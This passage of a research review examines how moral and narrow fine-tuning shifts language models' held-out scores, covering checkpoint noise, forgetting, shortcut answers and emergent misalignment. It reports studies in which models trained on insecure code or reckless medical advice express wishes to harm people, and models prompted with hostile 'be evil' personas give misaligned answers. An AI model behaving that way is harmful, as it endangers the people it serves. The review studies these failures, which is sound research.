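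The other six checkpoints would then average about 0.23 standard deviations below the true score, since the errors average to zero. The apparent fall from the peak to any other checkpoint would average about 1.6 standard deviations, even with no real decline.

Suppose the model had an even chance of making the deontological choice on six of the 50 dilemmas and always chose the same way on the other 44. The number of deontological choices would have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the expected fall from the peak would be about two choices. If both were on dilemmas where deontology stands alone, the score would fall from 0.657 to 0.46 at $\tau = 0.1$, or to 0.55 at $\tau = 0.18$.

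The assumptions overstate the effect of noise in two ways. First, the seven checkpoints were not equally good, since the model improved a lot early in training, so only the better ones were likely to get the highest score. With four equally good checkpoints, the highest score would be about 1.03 standard deviations above the true value, compared with 1.35 for seven. Second, neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair would reduce the figure for seven checkpoints from 1.35 to 0.96.

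Picking the peak also undermines the McNemar test, whose p-values assume that the two checkpoints were chosen before anyone saw the scores. The highest checkpoint will tend to outscore a later one by chance, so even six switches would be weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.03 normally is. A fairer comparison would use the curve to choose the two steps and then score both checkpoints on fresh dilemmas. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints would also help. In one of Wang's examples, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised one training method's lead over another from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

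Noise could therefore have produced the fall in the deontological curve, but with 50 dilemmas and one run, a real loss of three or four decisions would look the same.

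## What other moral fine-tuning runs show

Several other groups have trained language models on moral judgement and tested them on material the models had not seen. Held-out scores fell in some of these runs and rose in others. Most of the groups scored a model only before and after training, so their results can't show when a decline began or whether scores peaked partway through. If An and Du had tested their deontological model only at steps 0 and 150, they might have reported a simple improvement.

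### Opposite movements in one run

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the experiment closest to An and Du's. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model that already followed instructions, to argue dilemmas from an assigned ethical framework. They hoped a model that argued well would also judge well.

A larger Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts of duty from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and wrote each one as a set of logical formulas. A solver then checked that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. The 156 dilemmas that passed leave a model no easy compromise. However, the formulas can't express that one duty outweighs the other, so they don't determine a right answer.

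For each combination of dilemma and framework, the model wrote eight answers and then judged all 28 pairs of them twice, once in each order. If the two judgments differed, the pair counted as a tie. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues turned the wins, losses and ties into a reward and subtracted a penalty for answers longer than the group's average. Training ended after 48 steps, or two passes over the data.

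They then compared the trained model with the starting model on three benchmarks:

| Held-out test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, 680 ambiguous dilemmas | Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| ELEPHANT, 1,391 posts asking for advice | Answer is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| ELEPHANT | Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
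| ELEPHANT | Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| MORABLES, 709 fables | Model picks the right moral out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model hedged less, and its verdict depended less on which option came first. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before and accepted the user's framing more often. Its score on fables also fell by 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8, so the choice of fables probably doesn't explain the drop. On a 50-item test, a drop of that size would be only one or two items, too few to distinguish from noise.

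Each version of the model scored its own answers for framing, so the rise from 5.2% to 7.5% could partly reflect a change in the scorer. To check this, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the larger Gemma model rescore the same answers. It flagged far more of them, but the flagged share still rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%, which makes the direction of the change more certain than its size.

The last checkpoint of this run has smaller order effects than the first but lower accuracy on fables, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which matters more. A report that held-out performance fell is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

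De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not run these benchmarks on any checkpoint between the start and step 48, so the fable score may have dropped in the first few steps and stayed there, or climbed until halfway and then fallen. They did compare the style of the model's answers to the same dilemma on the first and second training passes. On the second pass, the model used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" less often. Of the style features they measured, these words of obligation were the most strongly linked to a high reward.

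So the model was still changing during the second pass, mostly in the rewarded direction. Some of the decline on fables may have come late, but only scores from intermediate checkpoints could confirm that. Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand in answers to Kantian prompts. Unlike An and Du's reward, this one had no bonus for such words.

Two variants of the run help to narrow down the causes. One used dilemmas that a model had invented. The other trained the model's preliminary reasoning as well as its visible answer, whereas the main run trained only the answer. In both, order effects stayed about as low as in the main run, but the model sided with the narrator more often. The variant that also trained the reasoning recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, but it accepted the user's framing even more often than the main model, by 5.8 points. Each variant was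 run with only one seed. Still, all three runs made the model more consistent without improving its judgement, so that finding has been replicated more than An and Du's peak has.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also put four worked examples in the starting model's prompt, without any training. Order effects fell to 2.1% and acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%, both larger changes than GRPO produced. Because the weights did not change, this trade-off can arise without overfitting or unstable updates. They suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict relies on the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. They did not run a matching test on fables, so the loss there may have a different cause.

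Because the model was its own judge, training also changed the reward. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. It gave no stable preference on 33.5% of the pairs before training and 47.3% afterwards, mostly because its choice changed when the order of the arguments was swapped. On the pairs that both versions could decide, agreement with people stayed at about 82%. If the judge also became less stable on the model's own answers, the reward became worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones as the run went on, which could not happen with An and Du's fixed answer key.

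### Gains measured at one point

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning with a real-world part and a part that requires a named philosophical theory. They compared GRPO with four other reinforcement learning methods:

- PPO is the older method that GRPO simplifies.
- REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group of answers.
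- DAPO modifies GRPO by loosening the upper clip and skipping prompts whose sampled answers all earn the same reward.
- FlowRL trains a model to produce answers in proportion to their rewards, which should preserve more variety.

Every method improved on the starting model. Scores run from −1 to 1:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, real-world | Qwen2.5-7B, theory | Llama-3.1-8B, real-world | Llama-3.1-8B, theory |
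|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

DAPO beat GRPO by 0.13 to 0.21. The reason for the gap is unclear because these are single scores from trained models. GRPO may have levelled off early, still been improving when training ended, or peaked and then declined. If it declined, an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have come close to DAPO.

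It is also unclear whether these scores are fully held-out. MoReBench was intended only for evaluation, and in describing their setup, Zhang and colleagues don't say which scenarios they kept out of training. If the training and test scenarios overlapped, the scores measure how well the models learned their training material. The table also doesn't show whether GPT-5 or the small trained judge gave the scores. If the small judge did, a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would look like a better reasoner.

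Zhang and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of the noise, since averaging eight answers per question instead of scoring one changed scores by up to 0.05. PPO and GRPO tied at 0.55 for Qwen on the theory questions with one answer per question, but with eight, GRPO led 0.54 to 0.50. DAPO's lead over GRPO is well above 0.05.

The researchers had expected FlowRL to do best, since moral questions seem to allow many good answers. But in the examples they plotted, high-scoring answers to moral questions were more alike than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems. A model whose answers become less varied during training may therefore lose little on this benchmark, at least under these rubrics.

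A much larger study at OpenAI found gains on most tests and few losses. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations to elicit fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve subject areas. They trained one model on reinforcement learning data made up of 5% these conversations and 95% the usual data, and a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of compute.

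The model with the trait data scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model. It also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In another version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

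The comparison model is a strength of this design because it separates the effect of the trait data from the other effects of training. But the comparison doesn't show how either model's score changed over time. If both models got worse on a deception test during training, but the trait model got worse more slowly, the trait model would still count as better on that test.

The mixture of data may also have protected the model. It kept training on other skills with 95% of the usual data, whereas An and Du's model trained only on dilemmas once reinforcement learning began. Repeating An and Du's run with other data mixed in and comparing the two curves would test this idea.

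Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether models that do well on one alignment test do well on others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. That figure compares different models, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' results suggest that checkpoints of a single run don't always behave more uniformly.

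### A model that answered yes every time

A held-out score can also rise because a model has learned a good default answer. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the role of one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. In some questions they judged whether their share was acceptable, and in others they chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate.

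They fine-tuned two models, Phi-4 and Gemma-3, to predict people's answers. The training set had 1,190 answers about 298 divisions of treasure, and the test set had 310 answers about 74 other divisions. Training was a single pass of supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the percentage of test answers that matched a person's:

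| Question | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma-3 before | Gemma-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? (only own share visible) | 55.7 | 78.7 | 32.8 | 70.5 |
| Acceptable? (all shares visible) | 27.4 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Acceptable? (others' valuations visible too) | 5.7 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 64.2 |
| Keep or swap? (all shares visible) | 80.6 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 16.4 |
| Keep or swap? (others' valuations visible too) | 60.7 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 17.9 |
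| All questions | 46.0 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 49.7 |

Han and colleagues found that Phi-4, despite its good overall score, called every share acceptable, even the unfair ones, when it could see all the shares. Most people had accepted their share in these questions, so always answering "Yes" scored well. Gemma-3 ended with exactly the same scores as Phi-4 on the same two kinds of question, 79.5% and 64.2%, so it probably always answered "Yes" as well.

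Part of Phi-4's gain may come from something other than better judgments of fairness. When others' valuations were visible, always answering "Yes" scored 64.2%, so always answering "No" would have scored 35.8%. Phi-4 started at 5.7%. Either it disagreed with people almost every time, or many of its early answers were marked wrong for another reason, such as their format. In the second case, some of the improvement came from learning how to answer.

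An and Du's test has a similar weakness, since a model that always chose option A would score well on deontology. Counting the A and B answers at each checkpoint would show whether the deontology score rose and fell with the share of A answers.

Gemma-3 lost more than 40 points on both kinds of question about swapping. It had made only one pass over the data, although each division of treasure came up about four times with different people's answers. So held-out scores can fall sharply without many passes. Gemma-3 also trained on batches half the size of Phi-4's at the same learning rate, so it made about twice as many updates. That might explain why it did worse, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Han and colleagues conclude that the existing data on human fairness judgements are too small for this kind of training.

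### A flat reward and a falling score

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) used a method from Tennant and colleagues to train models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma instead of written dilemmas. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Some models were rewarded only with the points they won in the game. Others received an extra reward for moral moves, or for reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated as morally good. An and Du's work inspired the reward for reasoning.

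The held-out test consisted of 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. Singh reports one score before training and one after it for each condition:

| Model | Before training | Game points only | Plus reward for moral moves | Plus reward for moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.0% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 81.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.5% |
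| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The largest model, 27B, lost 11.5 points (a net 23 of 200 questions) with either moral reward, but almost nothing when it trained for game points alone. By the McNemar test, that loss is significant unless the model changed its answer on more than about 137 questions. Singh checked that the model's answers were still readable, so its judgements had changed. The smaller models lost nothing, and Singh doesn't explain the difference.

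The same training made the 27B model much more likely to keep making ethical choices when given hostile instructions to adopt an unethical persona, although some kinds of role-play could still get it to choose unethically. Training with random rewards did not produce this improvement. As in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' run, one held-out measure improved while another got worse.

In a follow-up with the 27B model, Singh added hostile personas to some of the training games. The model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the reward for moral moves was positive in only 10 of 3,040 sampled answers. The model became more robust, but its ETHICS accuracy after moral training was still only 67–68%, even though an early-stopping rule had ended both moral runs at episode 95. The training curve stayed flat, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed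 both the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy.

Singh used five seeds in the follow-up and found that robustness varied little between them. However, the untrained model's scores varied at least as much as those of the morally trained models. The spread may therefore come mostly from randomness in the answers and be a poor measure of how much training runs differ.

After moral training, up to 82% of the 9B model's answers to the ETHICS questions were unreadable under some of the hostile instructions, while the untrained model still answered normally. Singh left those results out of the main conclusions. Moral training can therefore damage a model's answer format in some conditions and not in others, and such damage is one possible explanation for the fall in An and Du's curve.

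### Scores taken during training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, measured accuracy throughout training. They trained BERT, an early language model often used for classification, to identify which moral foundation, such as fairness or respect for authority, was behind a short text. Training made ten passes over 7,500 examples. Some versions of the task used descriptions of situations and others used rules of thumb, such as that people who crash into a car should pay for the repairs.

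In every version, accuracy was much higher on the training examples than on held-out ones. For the rules of thumb, training accuracy approached 100% within several passes. Liu and colleagues describe this gap at length but don't mention held-out accuracy falling late in training.

Their explanation is that situations with the same moral foundation can have almost nothing else in common. One dataset gives the same label, subversion of authority, to throwing a child out of his own birthday party and to not telling one's mother about smoking weed. Learning to label the first doesn't help a model label the second. More training examples brought no improvement on one dataset and only a little on the other, while a model trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews kept improving.

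So a model can memorise moral examples almost perfectly without its held-out accuracy falling. Overfitting might still explain An and Du's curve, but only if what the model memorised interfered with decisions on new dilemmas that it had previously got right. BERT is a much older and smaller model that only picks a label, so a model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write rules of thumb and moral judgements. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a development set and reported its scores on a separate test set, which avoids inflated scores. However, the results don't show what happened after that checkpoint.

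A rise and fall like the one in An and Du's run appears in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), although its models were not trained on moral dilemmas. One model was first trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

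OpenAI tested the three models during reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act. The score of the model trained on text about bad behaviour rose and then fell, while the other two scores stayed level or fell slightly. The reinforcement learning didn't reward moral choices, so over-optimisation of a moral reward can't explain the rise and fall, and neither can memorised dilemmas.

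Reinforcement learning may have quickly undone the effect of the documents about bad behaviour while slowly lowering the scores of all three models. The score of the model that started lowest would then rise at first and decline later. An and Du's deontological score could have risen and fallen in a similar way, with a fast gain from learning the framework and a slower loss from something else. But OpenAI ran each condition only once and does not explain the shape of the curve.

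OpenAI also gave the same models conversational tests, including one on honesty and one on whether a model would resort to blackmail. On every test except the blackmail one, scores improved during reinforcement learning. With only the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI would have seen one model's score peak and then decline, and no lasting improvement in the other two.

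## Overfitting: experiments that score every checkpoint

An and Du suggested overfitting as one reason the deontological score fell after step 75. Few published training runs on moral dilemmas include enough intermediate scores to test that idea. But researchers have scored many checkpoints of other fine-tuned models, including some trained to play a card game and others to write insecure code. These models got worse at something outside the trained task while still improving at the task, often before they had seen any training example twice.

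### How a small training set can do harm

A model trained on only 119 dilemmas could get worse at new ones by memorising answers, learning a shortcut or losing earlier abilities.

Memorised answers lower held-out scores when the model applies them to dilemmas where they are wrong. For example, a model rewarded for refusing to kill in the wounded-combatant dilemma may also refuse in a new dilemma about a soldier, even if the answer key gives the other action as the deontological choice. Researchers could test for this by editing the training dilemmas so that the deontological action changes, then checking whether later checkpoints give the old answer more often than earlier ones.

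A shortcut is a rule that earns reward without any moral reasoning, such as always choosing option A. An and Du's label counts show how well that rule would do. Over all 680 dilemmas, action 1 is the deontological choice in 508, the virtue choice in 486 and the utilitarian choice in 398. Dilemmas on which the three frameworks agree add equally to all three counts, so the differences of 22 and 110 must come from the 171 dilemmas on which they disagree. If the test dilemmas have the same mix and the softmax temperature is 0.18, a model that always answers A would get a deontological alignment score of

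$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(22/171)/0.18}+e^{-(110/171)/0.18}} \approx 0.66$$

The best score in the deontological run was 0.657, while a model that followed every deontological label would score about 0.91 at the same temperature. The scores for the other two frameworks suggest that An and Du's model wasn't always answering A, but a model could reach 0.657 without reading the dilemmas.

GRPO is also bad at correcting a shortcut once the model relies on it fully, because four answers that all choose A earn the same reward for their decision. Researchers could detect a shortcut by counting the A answers at each checkpoint or by repeating the test with the options swapped.

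Third, training may damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Answering a new dilemma requires understanding the situation, predicting the results of each action and stating a readable decision. Narrow training may weaken some of these abilities. Tests unrelated to the training data would reveal such a loss, and so would a count of unreadable answers.

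### A card game with a changed rule

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed record of a held-out score rising and then falling, in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They trained LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. With the cards 1, 3, king and 6, a right answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the test rule.

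During SFT, LLaMA stopped making format errors by about checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule peaked at 17.52%, or 41 of 234 problems, at checkpoint 140. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the same work, reports that accuracy was down to 8.97%, or 21 problems, at the end of SFT (checkpoint 1100). Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.38%. The draft describes this as recovering 85% of the loss, but the recovery calculated from its accuracies is 75%.

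LLaMA's drop of 20 problems is probably too large to be chance, though choosing the highest checkpoint exaggerates it a little. The exact position of the peak is less reliable, because checkpoint 100 scored only one problem lower. Qwen's results in the draft are much weaker evidence. Its accuracy fell from 19.67% to 17.09% and then rose to 19.66%, a change of six problems each way.

Meanwhile, accuracy on new hands of cards under the training rule kept rising throughout SFT. Jin and colleagues therefore say that the models did not overfit, and they call the decline OOD forgetting. In the deontological run, An and Du's test dilemmas came from the same dataset and answer key as their training dilemmas, so they correspond to new hands under the training rule, on which the card-game models kept improving, and not to hands under the changed rule.

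Repeated examples can't explain LLaMA's peak either. SFT used 100,000 examples in batches of 64. If checkpoint numbers count updates, the model had trained on about 9,000 of them by checkpoint 140. Even if each of the four GPUs processed 64 examples per update, the total would be about 36,000, well short of one pass through the data.

Jin and colleagues suggest why accuracy under the changed rule rose at first even as the loss on those answers got worse. To answer correctly, the model must turn the cards into numbers and then find a formula. After checkpoint 50, it increasingly read a king as 10 under both rules, but it also got better at finding formulas, which at first more than made up for the misreading. If formula-finding later improved more slowly while the misreading continued, accuracy would peak and then decline.

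### When reinforcement learning restored the lost accuracy

Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from SFT checkpoints between 0 and 1600 to find out when it helps. With PPO, GRPO's predecessor, LLaMA regained OOD accuracy only from checkpoints 420 to 1200. In that range the model solved roughly 40–80% of problems under the training rule, so its sampled answers included both successes and failures to learn from. Jin and colleagues attribute the limits of the range to this balance of rewards.

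They repeated the experiment on Qwen with GRPO and a group size of four, as in An and Du's run. The table shows a selection of the starting checkpoints, with accuracy in per cent:

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before GRPO | Changed rule, before GRPO | Changed rule, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 300 | 32.05 | 17.52 | 13.25 |
| 500 | 32.05 | 15.38 | 18.38 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
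| 1100 | 57.26 | 13.68 | 16.24 |
| 1300 | 60.70 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1600 | 67.52 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

GRPO raised OOD accuracy from every starting checkpoint between 400 and 1100, and lowered it from all the others. Starting from checkpoint 1300, it halved accuracy. The 40–80% range doesn't fit these results well, since GRPO helped a model that solved 32% of the training-rule problems and harmed one that solved 61%. Qwen's OOD accuracy before GRPO also rose and fell during SFT, so LLaMA's steady decline may not be typical.

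GRPO can therefore cause an OOD decline as well as reverse one. An and Du's SFT stage was short, so their starting model may have been more like Qwen's early checkpoints, from which GRPO did harm. Jin and colleagues provide an even closer parallel. They note in their appendix that longer reinforcement learning lowered accuracy under both rules, but they don't publish a curve or figures for the decline.

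They also ran GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B without any SFT first. After 400 steps, the model's score on a safety benchmark had fallen from 74.5 to 6.5, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 33.9 to 15.2. Its average accuracy on problems from the AMC mathematics competition rose slightly, from 52.0% to 53.1%, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed these declines.

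In a broader experiment, Jin and colleagues used a general collection of reasoning examples for SFT and a mathematics dataset for reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six OOD benchmarks fell from 55.26 to 51.11 during SFT, then partly recovered to 54.64 with reinforcement learning. The scores at its "OOD-max" checkpoint are identical to those of the model before any training, so the average declined from the start, without the initial rise seen in the card game.

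### What changed inside the card-game models

Jin and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline in the models' weights, using singular value decomposition. This method factors a weight matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions, called singular vectors. The numbers in $\Sigma$, called singular values, set how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each direction.

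Singular values changed by only about 0.005 at most between the OOD peak and the end of SFT. When Jin and colleagues put the peak checkpoint's singular values back into the final models, accuracy barely changed. Putting the old singular vectors back into LLaMA recovered OOD accuracy, but restoring them in most of the layers removed much of the model's skill at the game it was trained on.

This result is not very surprising, because if the singular values stay almost the same, nearly all of the change in the weights must be in the singular vectors, and restoring all of them nearly returns the model to the old checkpoint. Restoring only some of them is more informative. In LLaMA, OOD accuracy depended most on the first ten and last five layers, and on the directions with the largest and smallest singular values. Qwen's OOD accuracy changed little whichever vectors were restored.

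Jin and colleagues also measured how far the singular vectors had rotated from the starting model. In the matrix they plot, the angles after SFT and after reinforcement learning are almost the same, so the amount of rotation can't explain why accuracy fell in one stage and recovered in the other. They leave the mechanism open.

The analysis did suggest a way to reduce the damage. At each SFT step, they removed the part of the update that would rotate the $k$ leading directions:

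$$\tilde{G} = (I-U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I-V_kV_k^\top)$$

where $G$ is the original gradient. At checkpoint 800, the protected model got 11.54% under the changed rule, compared with 5.98% for ordinary SFT, and did slightly better under the training rule too. By checkpoint 1200 the protected model had dropped to 7.69% and the ordinary one to 4.70%. Protection slowed the decline in this run but did not prevent it.

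### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a simpler predictor of forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, producing dozens of models per task with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

At the same level of skill on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less, even though their training included no KL penalty. The best predictor of forgetting was the average KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

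$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. SFT on an arbitrary set of correct labels moved the network far from its starting point and made it forget a lot. Reinforcement learning moved it less, because the method samples from the network's own outputs and so tends to reinforce correct answers the network already gives.

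SFT on the correct labels that required the smallest KL change produced a network that forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on the answers the network ended up giving, not on the training algorithm. In this small experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that GRPO forgets less than SFT, but it finds KL divergence to be a weaker predictor of forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. Jin and colleagues' GRPO run without SFT is another reason for caution, because the model lost almost all of its score on a safety test. They don't report the run's KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the loss came with a large one.

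For the deontological run, these results make forgetting less likely than it would be if An and Du had relied on SFT, but they don't rule it out. Shenfeld and colleagues measured drops in performance on unrelated tasks, whereas the deontological score fell on the trained task. Forgetting could explain that fall only if the model lost an ability it needed for new dilemmas. In that case, scores on unrelated tests of comprehension and reasoning should also fall after step 75, and KL divergence would probably rise.

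### Misalignment after training on insecure code

Research on emergent misalignment has also produced many checkpoint scores. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a wish to harm people.

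In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of code, including insecure code, and a second copy on secure code for comparison. They trained the open models for a single pass of about 43 steps, so no example came up twice.

In the misalignment test, the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than the secure-code copy.

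GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both of the seeds used, and three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint without significant misalignment. The table gives this last "safe" step, out of 40, and in brackets the share of its final skill at writing insecure code that the model had by then:

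| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | step 24 (96.6%) | step 12 (75.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | step 8 (93.3%) | step 8 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no significant misalignment | step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | no significant misalignment | step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | no significant misalignment | step 36 (98.5%) |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at the safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task skill. Misalignment came mostly from the part of training that added little skill. The timing varied with the seed. Qwen3-235B had a safe checkpoint at step 24 with one seed. With the other, it had one only at step 12, when it had learned three quarters of the task.

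"Safe" here means only that the difference between the two copies had a p-value of at least 0.05, which doesn't show that there was no harm. With one seed, the final insecure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below its secure-code copy, but the run did not count as misaligned because the difference wasn't significant. Qwen3-235B did count as misaligned, with a smaller but significant difference of 1.02 points. The search also worked backwards from the end of training and took the first non-significant result, so a late checkpoint could pass as safe by chance even if earlier ones had failed.

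Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the models hostile instructions, such as to be evil, and measured how often their answers were misaligned. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, depending on the instruction, which was close to the fully trained version's 52–53% and far above the secure-code version's 21–27%. Under the "evil" instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%. Early stopping may therefore have prevented misalignment in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen.

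The timing was different on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores got significantly worse in 13 runs. In 11 of them, the model had learned at least 93% of the task before this happened. In the other two, scores fell almost from the start, when the model had learned less than 6% of the task, so stopping early could not have helped.

Training on reckless medical advice gave much worse results. All 12 open models became misaligned, and none had made at least 90% of its progress at any safe checkpoint. One model had no safe checkpoint, and the others had their last one between steps 1 and 4. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress here by training loss rather than a test of the skill, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for code. They argue that bad medical advice is so close to the harmful behaviour measured by the sentence completions that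 a model can hardly learn one without showing the other.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of the task skill. The experiment tested only one reduced rate, so it isn't clear whether a different rate would have removed the remaining gap or whether some misalignment comes with learning the task.

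### How early the side effects begin

In a small study, *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on flawed medical or mathematical examples and tested it for misalignment every two steps. In the medical runs, fabricated claims appeared from step 2 and malicious answers at steps 14–16, within the first 3–4% of training. In the mathematics runs, malicious answers appeared only at steps 160–186 and remained very rare.

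This conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein's results than it appears to from the headline figures. With medical training, they also found misalignment within the first tenth of the run. The late onset came from training on code, which Park and colleagues didn't test. Percentages of a run are also a poor basis for comparison, because the same step is a smaller percentage of a longer run. Step 16 is less than 4% of the way through Park and colleagues' runs, which lasted more than 400 steps, but it would be 40% of the way through a 40-step run.

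The training method also affects the timing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models became misaligned in far fewer steps with SFT than with reinforcement learning. We therefore can't use the SFT runs to judge whether the decline An and Du found at step 75 of a reinforcement learning run came early or late.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, presents a stronger challenge to the idea of a safe interval. They trained models from the Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families on several kinds of bad examples and found that harmlessness on unrelated questions generally fell along with the training loss. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate did not make the models much more harmless at the same training loss. These results suggest that stopping training early makes a model safer mainly because the model has learned less.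 Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs can still be consistent with this, since a model's training loss may keep falling after its measured skill has levelled off.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the order in which behaviours change during such training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, a model's style and persona changed first and its alignment last, and alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. If moral training follows a similar order, the deontological model may have adopted the vocabulary of duty well before its decisions settled. Counting keywords and decisions separately at each checkpoint would show whether it did.

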